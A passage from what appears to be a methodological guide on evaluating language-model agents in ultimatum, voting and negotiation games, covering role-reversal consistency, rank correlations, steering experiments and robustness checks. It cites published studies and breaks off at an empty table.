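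The agent's ultimatum offer can also be used as a test, but only if the evaluator measures how likely the agent thinks each amount is to be accepted.

#### Why ultimatum offers give the wrong beta

Corazzini and colleagues estimated Gemma-7B's beta at 0.542 from its average ultimatum offer. They interpret this as a strong aversion to unfair advantage. But the estimate attributes the whole offer to this aversion, when part of it may be a response to the risk of rejection.

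The selfish proposer in the earlier example offers 50 points because it thinks the responder has only a 75% chance of accepting 40. With those beliefs, a proposer with any beta from zero to just below one would make the same offer, so the offer contains no information about beta within that range. Estimating beta without accounting for the risk of refusal would give the selfish proposer a value of at least 0.5.

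Risk aversion adds to the problem, because a proposer that dislikes risk will offer more to secure a deal, even if it doesn't mind getting more than the other player. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds risk aversion in every model it tests, so it is a plausible explanation for language models' higher offers too.

Fear of refusal raises offers, and so raises the estimate of a model's aversion to being ahead, but some models offer less when the other player can refuse. In the tests by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-4 offered less than half of what it gave as dictator, so an estimate based on its offers would make it look much less averse to being ahead than one based on its gifts.

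The choice of method affects Corazzini and colleagues' main conclusion about fairness, which is that Gemma-7B reverses the human pattern. They base this on an alpha estimate of 0.454, which is below their estimate of beta. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that Fehr and Schmidt assumed beta to be no larger than alpha. Comparing the two estimates is unreliable because the offers can't identify beta and the alpha estimate conflicts with the model's own reported threshold. The reversal could still be real, since a language model doesn't have to meet an assumption about people.

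Ross and colleagues say that they follow Blanco and colleagues' method, but they fit both parameters to play in the ultimatum game, whereas Blanco and colleagues took beta from the modified dictator game. Ross and colleagues found lower alphas in language models than in people, and betas that were similar or higher. Corazzini and colleagues describe their results as consistent with Ross's earlier work. This agreement only weakly supports the reversed pattern, because larger offers made to avoid refusal could have raised beta in both studies. A dictator game with Gemma-7B would test this directly, since a beta of 0.542 predicts that the model gives exactly half.

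### Rank consistency

To measure rank consistency, the evaluator gives each agent one score as proposer and one as responder, ranks the agents on each score, and calculates the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. The formula assumes no ties. The proposer score can be the agent's average offer, and the responder score can be its threshold. If some agents have no clear threshold, a better responder score is the share of below-half offers in a fixed schedule that each agent refuses.

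Araujo and Uhlig's six models, ordered from lowest to highest average offer, are GPT-5 mini, Gemma, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3, Mistral and Llama 3.2. Ordered the same way by average threshold, they are GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3, Gemma, DeepSeek, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

The correlation between the roles is high but uncertain, and it depends partly on GPT-5 mini, which is lowest on both measures. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.60. An approximate 95% interval for all six models runs from −0.1 to 0.97.

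Rank consistency and role-reversal consistency also differ in these results. When the six models play for themselves against an AI with $10, all offer more than their own threshold, but the rank correlation is only 0.37. When they advise a human proposer but act as the AI responder themselves, the correlation is about 0.83, although DeepSeek and Gemma would refuse the offers they recommend.

#### Correcting for noise

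Random variation in the scores usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If chance alone changes an agent's rank from one test to the next, its ranks in the two roles can't match closely. The evaluator can estimate how much this matters by splitting the data for each role into two halves, scoring every agent on both halves and correlating the two sets of scores. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the full score is 2r / (1 + r). The corrected correlation between the roles is then:

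corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(proposer reliability × responder reliability)

With an observed correlation of 0.40 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the corrected value is 0.40 / √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. The formula was derived for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations.

The correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. With ten agents, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of −0.31 to 0.82. Applying the correction to both ends gives −0.49 to 1.30, although a correlation can't be higher than 1. The result is compatible with anything from a moderately negative relationship to a perfect one. The evaluator should also report the uncorrected correlation, and use more runs to make a noisy score more reliable before relying on the correction.

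#### How many agents are enough

The next table shows approximate 95% intervals for ordinary correlations. Those for rank correlations are slightly wider.

| Observed correlation | 10 agents | 30 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.36 to 0.36 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.4 | −0.31 to 0.82 | 0.05 to 0.66 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

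With ten agents, even a correlation of 0.6 is statistically compatible with no relationship. A low correlation in such a small group doesn't prove that the roles are independent, although Sakhawat and Sadab described it as proof in their study of eight models.

Thousands of extra runs with the same ten models would make each score more precise but would hardly narrow the interval around the correlation, which depends mainly on the number of agents. Related models also add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Seven of the twelve models in Bin Tareaf's study belong to the Qwen family, and similar training could give several of them the same pair of ranks. The evaluator can check how much each family affects the correlation by recalculating it with that family left out.

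### What to report

| Question | Main result | Report alongside it | Error this helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the agent accept its own offers? | Own-offer acceptance rate with a 95% interval, and the margin if there is a clear threshold | Frequency of each offer, acceptance rate at each offer, and acceptance rate for other agents' offers | Treating an agent that accepts everything as fair |
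| Does one set of preferences explain both roles? | Alpha, beta and the percentage of new choices they predict | The game behind each estimate, the agent's beliefs, and the percentage a payoff-maximising model predicts | Mistaking fear of refusal for generosity, or easy predictions for a good fit |
| Are agents that are fairer in one role also fairer in the other? | Rank correlation with a 95% interval, before and after correcting for noise | Number of agents and model families, reliability of both scores, and a plot of offers against thresholds | Drawing a firm conclusion from a few related models |
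| Under what conditions do the results hold? | Separate results for each pie size, principal and counterpart | Exact model versions, prompts, temperature, number of runs and number of discarded replies | Hiding a negative margin in one condition behind a positive average |

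## Finding out why the two roles disagree

Suppose an agent offers 20 points out of 100 as proposer but refuses anything below 35 as responder. It fails the role-reversal test, for at least four possible reasons. The agent may have different preferences in the two roles, or wrong beliefs about what its counterpart will accept. It may not work out how much its offer gives the counterpart. Or it may be following an instruction, such as an order to bargain hard. How to correct the mismatch depends on the reason, because a clearer display of the payoffs won't change an agent that is doing what its principal asked.

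### Four explanations and their tests

Each explanation predicts how the agent will react when the evaluator changes one part of the task.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Different preferences in each role | Present the same choice between payoffs under both role labels | The agent chooses differently although the payoffs are identical |
| Wrong beliefs about the counterpart | Ask how likely the counterpart is to accept each offer, then give the agent the true rates | The estimates are wrong, and the offer changes after the correction |
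| Failure to work out the counterpart's payoffs | Display both players' payoffs for every possible offer | The offer changes although the display adds no new information |
| Obedience to instructions | Change or remove the instruction in both roles | The gap between the roles closes or changes direction |

An easy first test is to change the instruction. "Get the best deal you can" could lead an agent to offer less and demand more, since both look like tough bargaining. If the gap closes under a neutral instruction, the original wording caused it, and the principal may have wanted that result.

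To test beliefs, the evaluator compares the agent's estimates with the counterpart's actual acceptance rates. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Offer | Estimated chance of acceptance | Actual chance | Earnings the agent expects | Actual average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 30% | 64 | 24 |
| 40 | 95% | 90% | 57 | 54 |

This proposer offers 20 because it overestimates the chance of acceptance. If it saw the actual rates and still offered 20, wrong beliefs alone would not explain the offer. The evaluator should ask for the estimates in a separate run, since an agent that has just thought about refusal may make a different offer. Proposers in the Golden Rule experiment gave such estimates and were mostly too pessimistic, but none of the language-model experiments in this section included them.

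An agent may state both players' payoffs correctly when asked but still ignore them when making an offer, so a comprehension question can't replace the test in which the evaluator displays the payoffs beside every option.

To test for different preferences, the evaluator can let the agent choose between an 80-20 split in its own favour and an even split, neither of which the other player can refuse. The prompt calls the agent "proposer" in one run and "responder" in another. Neither beliefs nor arithmetic can explain a difference between the two answers, but the labels might, if the model associates them with published experiments. A third run that calls the agent "player A" would help to check this. Even so, different preferences are easiest to defend once the other three explanations have failed.

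Several explanations can be true of the same agent, so each test should change only one thing.

### Offers that another player always vetoed

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested whether showing a summary of the payoffs changes a proposer's offers. Qwen3-Next-80B played all three representatives, each prompted to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative requested a plan, and then another, the proposer, chose the only plan to go to a vote. All three voted, and a single "no" gave every group its fallback payoff.

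The table shows the payoffs in one of the games.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, which the second representative requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| P2, which the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| P3, the fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer offered P2, under which the requesting group would have lost 9 points. That group's representative voted no, and all three groups got the fallback. The proposer could have offered P4, which would have given every group more than the fallback and the proposer's own group 6 points more than the requested plan.

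In the main experiment, Ali gave each of 60 games of this kind to two copies of the proposer. Both copies saw all the payoffs, the request, a definition of a gain and a reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. One copy also saw the last column of the table, which gives the number of groups that would gain under each plan. An earlier experiment with 60 other games had added the column and the reminder together, so it couldn't separate their effects.

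| | Column and reminder added together | Only the column added |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually beneficial agreements without the column | 1 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Mutually beneficial agreements with the column | 37 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Games that reached one only with the column | 36 | 26 |
| Games that reached one only without it | 0 | 1 |
| Offers that would have cost the requesting group points | 82 | 83 |
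| Vetoes of those offers by the requesting group | 82 | 83 |

In the main experiment, the column raised the rate of mutually beneficial agreements by 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). Every mutually beneficial offer passed, with or without the column. In all 60 games, the requesting group's representative had asked for a plan that benefited everyone, and it vetoed all 83 offers that would have reduced its group's points.

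#### What the vetoes show about the proposer

The two copies of the proposer had the same instruction and payoffs, and the column contained only what the proposer could have counted for itself. Neither obedience nor missing information can therefore explain the difference between the copies. This supports the view that many of the proposer's bad offers came from failing to use the other groups' payoffs.

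The result doesn't show how the proposer reasoned once it had the column. As Ali points out, it could have succeeded by choosing any plan marked "3", without predicting any votes. The reminder about three yes votes may have made that number stand out. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so picking at random would have produced such a plan in half the games. The proposer with the column offered one in 52%. Without the column, the proposer did far worse than chance, because in 54 of 60 games it offered the plan that paid its own group the most if it passed.

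The proposer's choice between the two good plans is another reason for doubt. An agent that predicted the votes and wanted the most for its own group would always have chosen the plan that paid it more, which was P4 in the example. With the column, the proposer chose that plan 14 times and the requested plan 17 times. It may have given some weight to the request, or it may have stopped comparing plans once it found a "3".

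Majority voting would help show whether a proposer works out the votes or follows this simple rule. If two yes votes were enough, a proposer that worked out the votes should go back to P2, while one that looked for the highest count would still choose P1 or P4. Ali tested the column only under unanimity.

The experiment also doesn't rule out wrong beliefs as an explanation. In the example, P4 gives the proposer's group a safe 57 points if everyone votes for their own gain. P2 gives 77 points if it passes and 41 if it doesn't, so P2 is the better choice only if the proposer thinks it has more than a 44% chance of passing. A proposer that offered P2 and stated a 70% chance would have a wrong belief about the requesting group, while one that offered P2 and stated a 5% chance would have failed to use a correct belief.

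Voters were instructed to maximise their group's payoff, and a veto that gets the group 42 points instead of 33 does that, so the vetoes aren't evidence of fairness. The prompt also gave each voter a direct comparison between its own payoff under the offer and under the fallback. The proposer without the column had to work out the equivalent comparisons for two other groups from the table. Part of the apparent difference between the model's behaviour as proposer and as voter may therefore come from how much each prompt left it to work out.

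#### Earlier games with GPT-4.1

In an earlier study, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions that differed in whether the proposer saw the others' messages. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each one made some group lose points. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity protected the groups from losses, but mostly because offers failed and the groups got the fallback.

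A follow-up asked GPT-4.1 for new offers in the 12 unanimous games but did not put those offers to a vote. The model proposed the compromise once with the standard prompt and nine times with a longer one. The longer prompt stated how many groups gained, repeated the number of votes needed and told the proposer to assume that voters support a gain and oppose a loss. Because it supplied both a calculation and a belief about voters, either could have caused the improvement.

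### Knowing what the counterpart wants

A proposer can know what its counterpart wants and still use that knowledge poorly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each agent had its own random priorities. Depending on the condition, neither agent, one agent or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

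The scores below run from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.07 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.04 could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

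Not knowing what the other side wants doesn't explain the difference between the roles. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about its counterpart from the agent's written reasoning. Halfway through a negotiation, more than about 70% of the informed agents' beliefs matched one of the counterpart's top five priorities, including the direction, such as a lower price. Sellers used this knowledge to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers used it to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. This difference appeared in every condition, including the one in which neither side received a list.

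The buyers' and sellers' total scores aren't fully comparable, because the two roles had different permitted ranges for terms such as the price. The vehicle model, interior, warranty and service package allow a fairer comparison, because each side's favourite option was set at random in the same way. When the two favourites differed, the buyer got its own in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave up their preferred vehicle or interior didn't get a higher price in return, and the average price difference was under $1,000.

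A good negotiator concedes something it cares little about and asks for something it cares about more. When these agents moved towards the counterpart's wishes, they usually got nothing more on their own top priorities, or did worse on them. Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making each agent name one concession and one demand before every offer, but the final contracts were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, though the difference could be due to chance.

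These results suggest that the agents mostly understood what the counterpart wanted, but a seller may still have wrongly believed that the buyer would walk away unless it got everything on its list. Detecting that belief would require asking the seller how likely the buyer was to accept each contract. The final price also followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed either side's priorities, so some of the agents' behaviour may have come from adjusting the last number they saw.

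A model could still plausibly have different preferences in each role. It may have learned from text about shops and customer service that a seller should please the buyer. Replacing "buyer" and "seller" with neutral names, while keeping every payoff the same, would test this. The asymmetry may also be specific to one family of models. In Liang and Xu's wholesale negotiations, buyers did better than sellers in games between Qwen models but worse in games between OpenAI models.

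### Prompts to think about the other player

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants and intends. If a proposer makes bad offers because it doesn't consider the responder, prompting it to consider the responder should improve its offers. A similar prompt should have less effect on a responder in a one-round game, because the responder only has to decide whether the amount is good enough.

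Yadav and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt in their games with greedy, fair and selfless agents. In one, they asked the model for a decision without any reasoning, and in another they asked it to think step by step. In the other three, they asked it to consider its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. They ran 2,700 games on six models and scored how far each choice was from what they expected of a person with the assigned personality.

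The next table shows the improvement over the step-by-step prompt. A positive number always means closer agreement with the expected human behaviour.

| Prompt | Offers | Acceptances | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | +0.14 | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Consider yourself | +0.12 | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Consider the other player | +0.16 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |
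| Consider both | +0.14 | +0.25 | −0.21 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that different roles benefit from different kinds of reasoning. Proposers did best when they considered the other player, and responders accepted more appropriate offers when they considered both sides. But proposers did almost as well with no reasoning (0.14 against 0.16), so the table is little evidence that neglecting the responder caused their errors. Responders' refusals were also worse when they considered both sides than when they reasoned step by step.

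The evidence is weaker still because the games weren't independent. When the researchers refitted their statistical models to allow for this, most effects of the reasoning prompts disappeared, while the effects of the assigned personalities largely remained. The five-round format also gave responders a reason to predict the next offer. The scores measure how well an agent acts out its assigned personality, so a greedy agent that makes a fairer offer gets a worse score.

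The study also tested whether a reader can find the cause of a choice in the model's written reasoning. Three of the researchers and GPT-4o each judged 162 samples. The human judges mostly agreed on whether a proposal or decision matched its accompanying reasoning, but agreed much less on whether the reasoning fitted the agent's personality. On the personality question, GPT-4o's judgements of responders barely correlated with the human ones (0.03), apparently because it relied on the final decision and overlooked faults in the reasoning. An evaluator who uses a language model to read beliefs from such text, as Cosentino and colleagues did, should have people check a sample for each role separately.

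### Changing a disposition to see whether both roles move

If a single disposition produces both an agent's offers and its refusals, changing that disposition should affect both. If only the offers change, the two roles probably depend at least partly on different causes. For instance, in the tournament where one agent held money and another requested it, training a model to persuade changed how much it gave away as holder far more than how much it obtained as requester.

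The evaluator has to decide in advance which way the agent's behavior should change in each role, because "fairer", "kinder" and "less selfish" lead to different predictions for a responder.

| Disposition that becomes stronger | Offer | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal splits, in either direction | rises | rises |
| Concern for the other player's payoff | rises | falls |
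| Concern for one's own money only | falls | falls |
| Wish to see the other player lose | falls | rises |

An offer can also stay where it is in any of these cases if fear of refusal already determines it.

#### Steering internal features

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing one disposition in both roles. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B two dictator prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away an average of 49% of the money with "generous", 22% with "selfish", and 46% when the prompt contained neither word. They built a steering vector from the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts. This vector is a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activity while it answered a neutral prompt.

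Adding the vector raised both the model's ultimatum offers and its minimum acceptable offers, and subtracting it lowered both. The vector came only from the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, yet it changed which offers the model would accept as responder. In the trust game, adding the vector raised the average amount sent from 16% to 43% of the starting sum, and subtracting it lowered the average to 3%.

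This pattern matches the first row of the table, a dislike of unequal splits. The researchers describe the disposition as altruism, but a more altruistic responder should have accepted smaller offers.

A simpler explanation is that the vector may make the model give larger numbers in general. The generous answer in each of these games is a larger number, and so is a higher minimum. The researchers tested for this by adding the vector while the model solved three short arithmetic puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. But a puzzle has one correct answer, which leaves less room for a shift than a free choice between 0 and 100. Some of the features in the vector also make the words "split" and "50" more likely, so the vector may pull both answers towards an obvious number.

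Asking the responder for the *most* that the proposer may keep would be a better check. A stronger dislike of unequal splits should lower that number, while a general push towards large numbers would raise it.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, by contrast, counts accepting an offer as the altruistic choice for the responder. Llama-3.3-70B normally began to accept once an offer exceeded about 30 tokens out of 100, but it accepted as few as 10 when a prompt gave it an altruistic personality. This matches the second row of the table, concern for the other player's payoff. The two studies therefore use "altruism" for opposite changes in the responder's behavior, and an evaluator who combined their results as "effects of altruism" would find a contradiction that comes mostly from the definitions.

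The same researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether it will accept or reject an offer. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting the direction the probe found. This moved the acceptance threshold systematically, and they aimed for values between 30 and 60. A responder with a threshold of 60 would refuse an even split, which no level of inequality aversion can explain.

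It is unclear what this direction represents. The model accepted large offers more often than small ones, so the probe may have learned to recognise a large offer or a coming "accept" rather than altruism. The researchers steered only the responder, so they didn't test whether the same direction changes offers. A simple next step would be to steer the model as proposer. If steering moved the responder's threshold by 30 points but left the proposer's offers unchanged, the direction would be unlikely to represent a disposition that shapes behaviour in both roles.

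#### Dark personality traits

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) tested both roles with the personality profiles that lowered fair offers from 91% to 17%. The profiles describe levels of the "dark factor", the common core of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. They range from describing the model as rarely harming others to describing it as ruthlessly pursuing its own interests, often at the expense of others. Proposers chose between an even split of €40 and an 80-20 split in their own favour. Responders accepted or refused the 80-20 split.

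The human figures come from the data in *Toward a (more) parsimonious account* (Hilbig and Thielmann, 2025). Participants in that study answered a personality questionnaire. The table shows the percentage-point change from the lowest to the highest level of the trait.

| | Fair offers | Acceptance of the 80-20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 17 language models | −74.5 | +6.5 |
| People | −55.6 | −75.9 |

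Ferraz and colleagues say in their introduction that human responders with more of the trait are more willing to accept an unfair offer, but in their results, the odds of acceptance fell by about 60% for each standard deviation increase in the trait. The results are more credible because, if refusing counts as retaliation, they fit Hilbig and Thielmann's conclusion that the trait predicts antisocial behaviour in all eight of their games.

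People high in the trait therefore make less fair offers and refuse unfair ones more often, which matches the last row of the table of dispositions. Many of them would probably fail the role-reversal test. In the group with the highest scores, 66% of proposers chose the 80-20 split, but the size of the fall implies that at most 24% of responders accepted it. Different people played the two roles, but if the two samples were alike, at least 42% of this group would offer a split they would refuse themselves.

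The models didn't reproduce this. Their acceptance rate rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% at the middle one, then fell to 75% at the highest. The personality level accounted for 37% of the variation in offers but only 4% in responses. The choice of model mattered most for responses, accounting for 42% of the variation. Five of the 17 models always accepted the unfair split, whatever their personality.

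The results for the two roles may differ because the instruction is ambiguous for a responder, rather than because the models have one disposition for offers and another for responses. Someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests should take the €8, but someone who is willing to harm others might give it up to cost the proposer €32. The average would be flat if models interpreted the same words differently, or if a single model switched from one reading to the other as the descriptions became more extreme.

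The models' stated reasons changed much more than their choices. The share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest, and similar shifts appeared in both roles. The personality prompt clearly affected what the responders wrote. However, the answer format put the decision before the justification, so the text may have been a defence of a choice the model had already made.

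Ferraz and colleagues then changed the instruction for five of the models to spell out what each personality level meant for the payoffs in the agent's role. Among responders, the correlation between the trait and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46. Among proposers, the correlation between the trait and fair offers became only somewhat stronger, going from −0.57 to −0.70. Much of the difference between the roles therefore depended on how clearly the prompt told a responder what to do, which supports obedience as an explanation.

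The clearer instruction also made all five models behave less like human responders. It presented acceptance as the choice that earns more, so the more selfish agents accepted more often, whereas the more selfish people in the human data refused. To simulate those people, an evaluator would have to tell the agent whether its selfishness includes a willingness to give up money to make someone else lose money.

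## Checking that the result survives changes in the test

If an agent offers 25 points out of 100 but refuses anything below 30, it seems that it would reject its own offer. However, the test may have produced this result. The agent may have misunderstood the rules, reacted to the wording or layout of a prompt, or repeated what it had read about published experiments. The table gives a sample check for each possibility.

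| Check | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "You offer 30 of 100 points and the other player refuses. What does each of you get?" | "The other player offers you 30 of 100 points and you refuse. What does each of you get?" |
| Wording and format | Replace "points" with "dollars" | Replace "points" with "dollars" |
| Recall | State that the responder gets 60 points after a refusal, and see whether the offer rises to about 60 | State the same rule, and see whether the agent refuses 50 |

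An evaluator should apply every change to both roles. Suppose an agent's offer and its minimum both fall by 15 points when a prompt says "dollars" instead of "points":

| Wording | Offer | Minimum | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Points" in both roles | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| "Dollars" in both roles | 25 | 15 | +10 |
| "Dollars" for the proposer, "points" for the responder | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The agent would accept its own offer under either wording, and only the mixed test makes it look inconsistent.

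### Understanding of the rules

Ali tested the models on both jobs before the voting games began. Twelve questions asked the model to pick the plan that paid its own group the most, and twelve asked it to cast a deciding vote. A model needed 23 correct answers out of 24 and had to reject all six offers that would have reduced its group's points. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 23, while a 30-billion-parameter model scored 22 and didn't go on to the experiment.

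The questions for proposers covered only the model's own payoff, yet Qwen's later offers failed because they ignored what other groups would get. These questions should therefore also cover the counterpart's payoff. Ross and colleagues did this for the ultimatum game. For example, a model had to work out that an accepted offer of $4 out of $10 leaves the proposer with $6 and the responder with $4. A model passed if more than 80% of its answers were valid.

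Repeated games also require an agent to keep track of past moves, so an agent that fails to respond to repeated defection may have lost count. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked Llama 2 about the rules, the order of moves and the running totals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It did much worse on the totals when it had to add up the points itself, so they stated the totals in the final prompt. *Indirect tipping* (2026) used the same types of question with four newer models. Phi, Qwen and DeepSeek always gave the correct payoff for a single round, and Llama did so 82% of the time. The models' accuracy at counting how often a player had chosen an action ranged from 68% for Llama to 97% for Phi.

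An agent that answers correctly may still not use what it knows. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, everyone lost their savings with a known probability. A player who contributed a fair share kept 20 units. If nobody contributed, each player kept an average of 36 units at a 10% risk of loss and 4 at a 90% risk.

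The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When asked separately, several correctly identified which strategy paid more and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions hardly changed. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. A comprehension check can therefore exclude an agent that doesn't know the rules, but an agent that passes may still not apply them when it plays.

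### Wording and format

Bin Tareaf's SILICA tests of twelve small open-weight models change one feature of a game's prompt or setup at a time. Some changes affect only the form, such as showing the history as prose instead of a table or listing two actions in the opposite order. Others affect the content or conditions of play, such as giving the agent a selfish personality, asking it to reason step by step or shortening its memory.

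Changing the test's content significantly changed behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changing its form did so in 8 of 71. It is often reasonable for an agent to react to content, since giving it a selfish personality, for example, tells it to act differently, but a reaction to form is harder to defend. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40.

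Changes to the test that might seem neutral can have large effects. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. An evaluator who asks only the proposer to do this, and not the responder, may therefore measure the effect of the request instead of the effect of the role.

The 182 comparisons come from the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and a game about agreeing on a name. SILICA ran only two batches of 50 ultimatum games under each change, which is too few for a significance test. Across the changes of form, average offers still varied by 48 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 49 for Qwen3-4B, but didn't change for several other models. These figures cover only offers, so they don't show whether acceptance thresholds also changed.

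Some changes to the form of one role's task have no exact equivalent in the other's. An evaluator can swap "accept" and "reject" for a responder, but a proposer that names an amount has no such pair to swap. One solution is to have both roles choose from a list of amounts and reverse the list for both. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* uses the same 21 options for the proposer's offer and the responder's minimum.

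The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* are another useful starting point because, in both roles, they ask for the responder's share as a single whole number. If a new wording makes the model choose larger numbers in general, the offer and the minimum will both rise, and the margin between them will change less than either one.

### Recall of published experiments

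A recognition probe tests, outside the game, whether a model can name the experiment from its instructions. In Bin Tareaf's tests, the answer predicted none of the measured behaviour. Whether or not an agent can name the ultimatum game, it may be working out its own decision or repeating a familiar pattern. Bin Tareaf also named the experiment inside some prompts to see whether this changed how the models played.

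Changing the game gives stronger evidence. SILICA has four versions of each game:

- the standard version
- a new story and new names for the actions, with the same payoffs
- a new story with somewhat different numbers
- payoffs that make the well-known behaviour unprofitable.

In the last version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Last-round defection is familiar from the standard game, because the other player can no longer retaliate. Here it only lowered the model's score, so the model seems to be repeating a pattern learned from the standard game. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the final round with no incentive to.

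In the ultimatum game, SILICA guarantees the responder 40 points after a refusal. This works for testing responders, but it's a poor test of proposers because people offer about 40% in the standard game anyway, so a remembered offer would be almost the same as a calculated one. A guarantee of 60 points makes remembered and calculated choices differ in both roles. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, a payoff-maximising proposer that expects the responder to maximise its payoff too should offer about 60, and a payoff-maximising responder should refuse even an equal split.

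New stories need checking as well, because they can accidentally change the game. Chan and colleagues asked people and a language model to judge whether scenarios were true prisoner's dilemmas, and the judges approved up to 85% of those that weren't.

Apparent recall can also be a reaction to the order in which options are listed. In SILICA's naming game, 24 copies of a model had to agree on one of ten names, and with six of the models they did so almost immediately. Bin Tareaf first concluded that these models were recalling a known answer, but then noticed that every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own random order, seven of eight models still always reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. An evaluator should therefore shuffle the options for each agent before attributing a shared choice to memory.

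### Comparing an agent with the human average

A small or noisy sample can miss a large difference between an agent's average offer and the human average, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they match. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that they match. The evaluator decides in advance how large a difference would still count as a match, then concludes that the agent matches only if the data rule out anything larger.

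Bin Tareaf allowed 5 percentage points on either side of the human average of 40% for ultimatum offers. A model matches the human average if the whole 90% confidence interval for its own average lies between 35% and 45%. The next table applies this rule to two invented agents, each with six batches of games and an average offer of 42%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between batches | 1 point | 5 points |
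| Standard error (standard deviation / √6) | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| 90% interval (42 ± 2.02 × standard error) | 41.2% to 42.8% | 37.9% to 46.1% |
| Significantly different from 40%? | yes | no |
| Equivalent to 40%? | yes | not shown |

Agent A is measurably more generous than people, but the difference is too small to matter. Agent B could be offering as much as 46%, so the evaluator can't claim that it matches people.

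Of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested, only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average for ultimatum offers, and none matched it for dictator giving. Six of the others were too generous to match the ultimatum average, offering 49% to 51%. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last.

A model can match people in one role but not the other. Qwen2.5-14B offered 40%, the human average, but its threshold for accepting offers as responder moved in the wrong direction when refusing became more profitable. It also offered 40% in nearly every batch, so its offers didn't vary as human offers do. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that matching an average is a weaker test than matching a whole distribution, and that most of the human data come from university students in Western countries.

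### Why fifty runs are not fifty observations

Running one prompt fifty times gives weak evidence of how an agent would respond to another wording, and no evidence about other models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated replies may be independent draws from one model's possible answers, but aren't independent in the way different people's answers are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such replies as if they came from separate participants.

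Testing several wordings reveals the problem. Suppose an evaluator takes the design that Einwiller and colleagues used for dictators, with ten wordings and ten runs of each, applies it to both roles of the ultimatum game and calculates a margin for each wording. Two wordings give a margin of +20 points, five give +10, and the remaining three give 0, −10 and −20. For simplicity, all ten runs of a given wording have the same result.

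| Unit of analysis | Observations | Average margin | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
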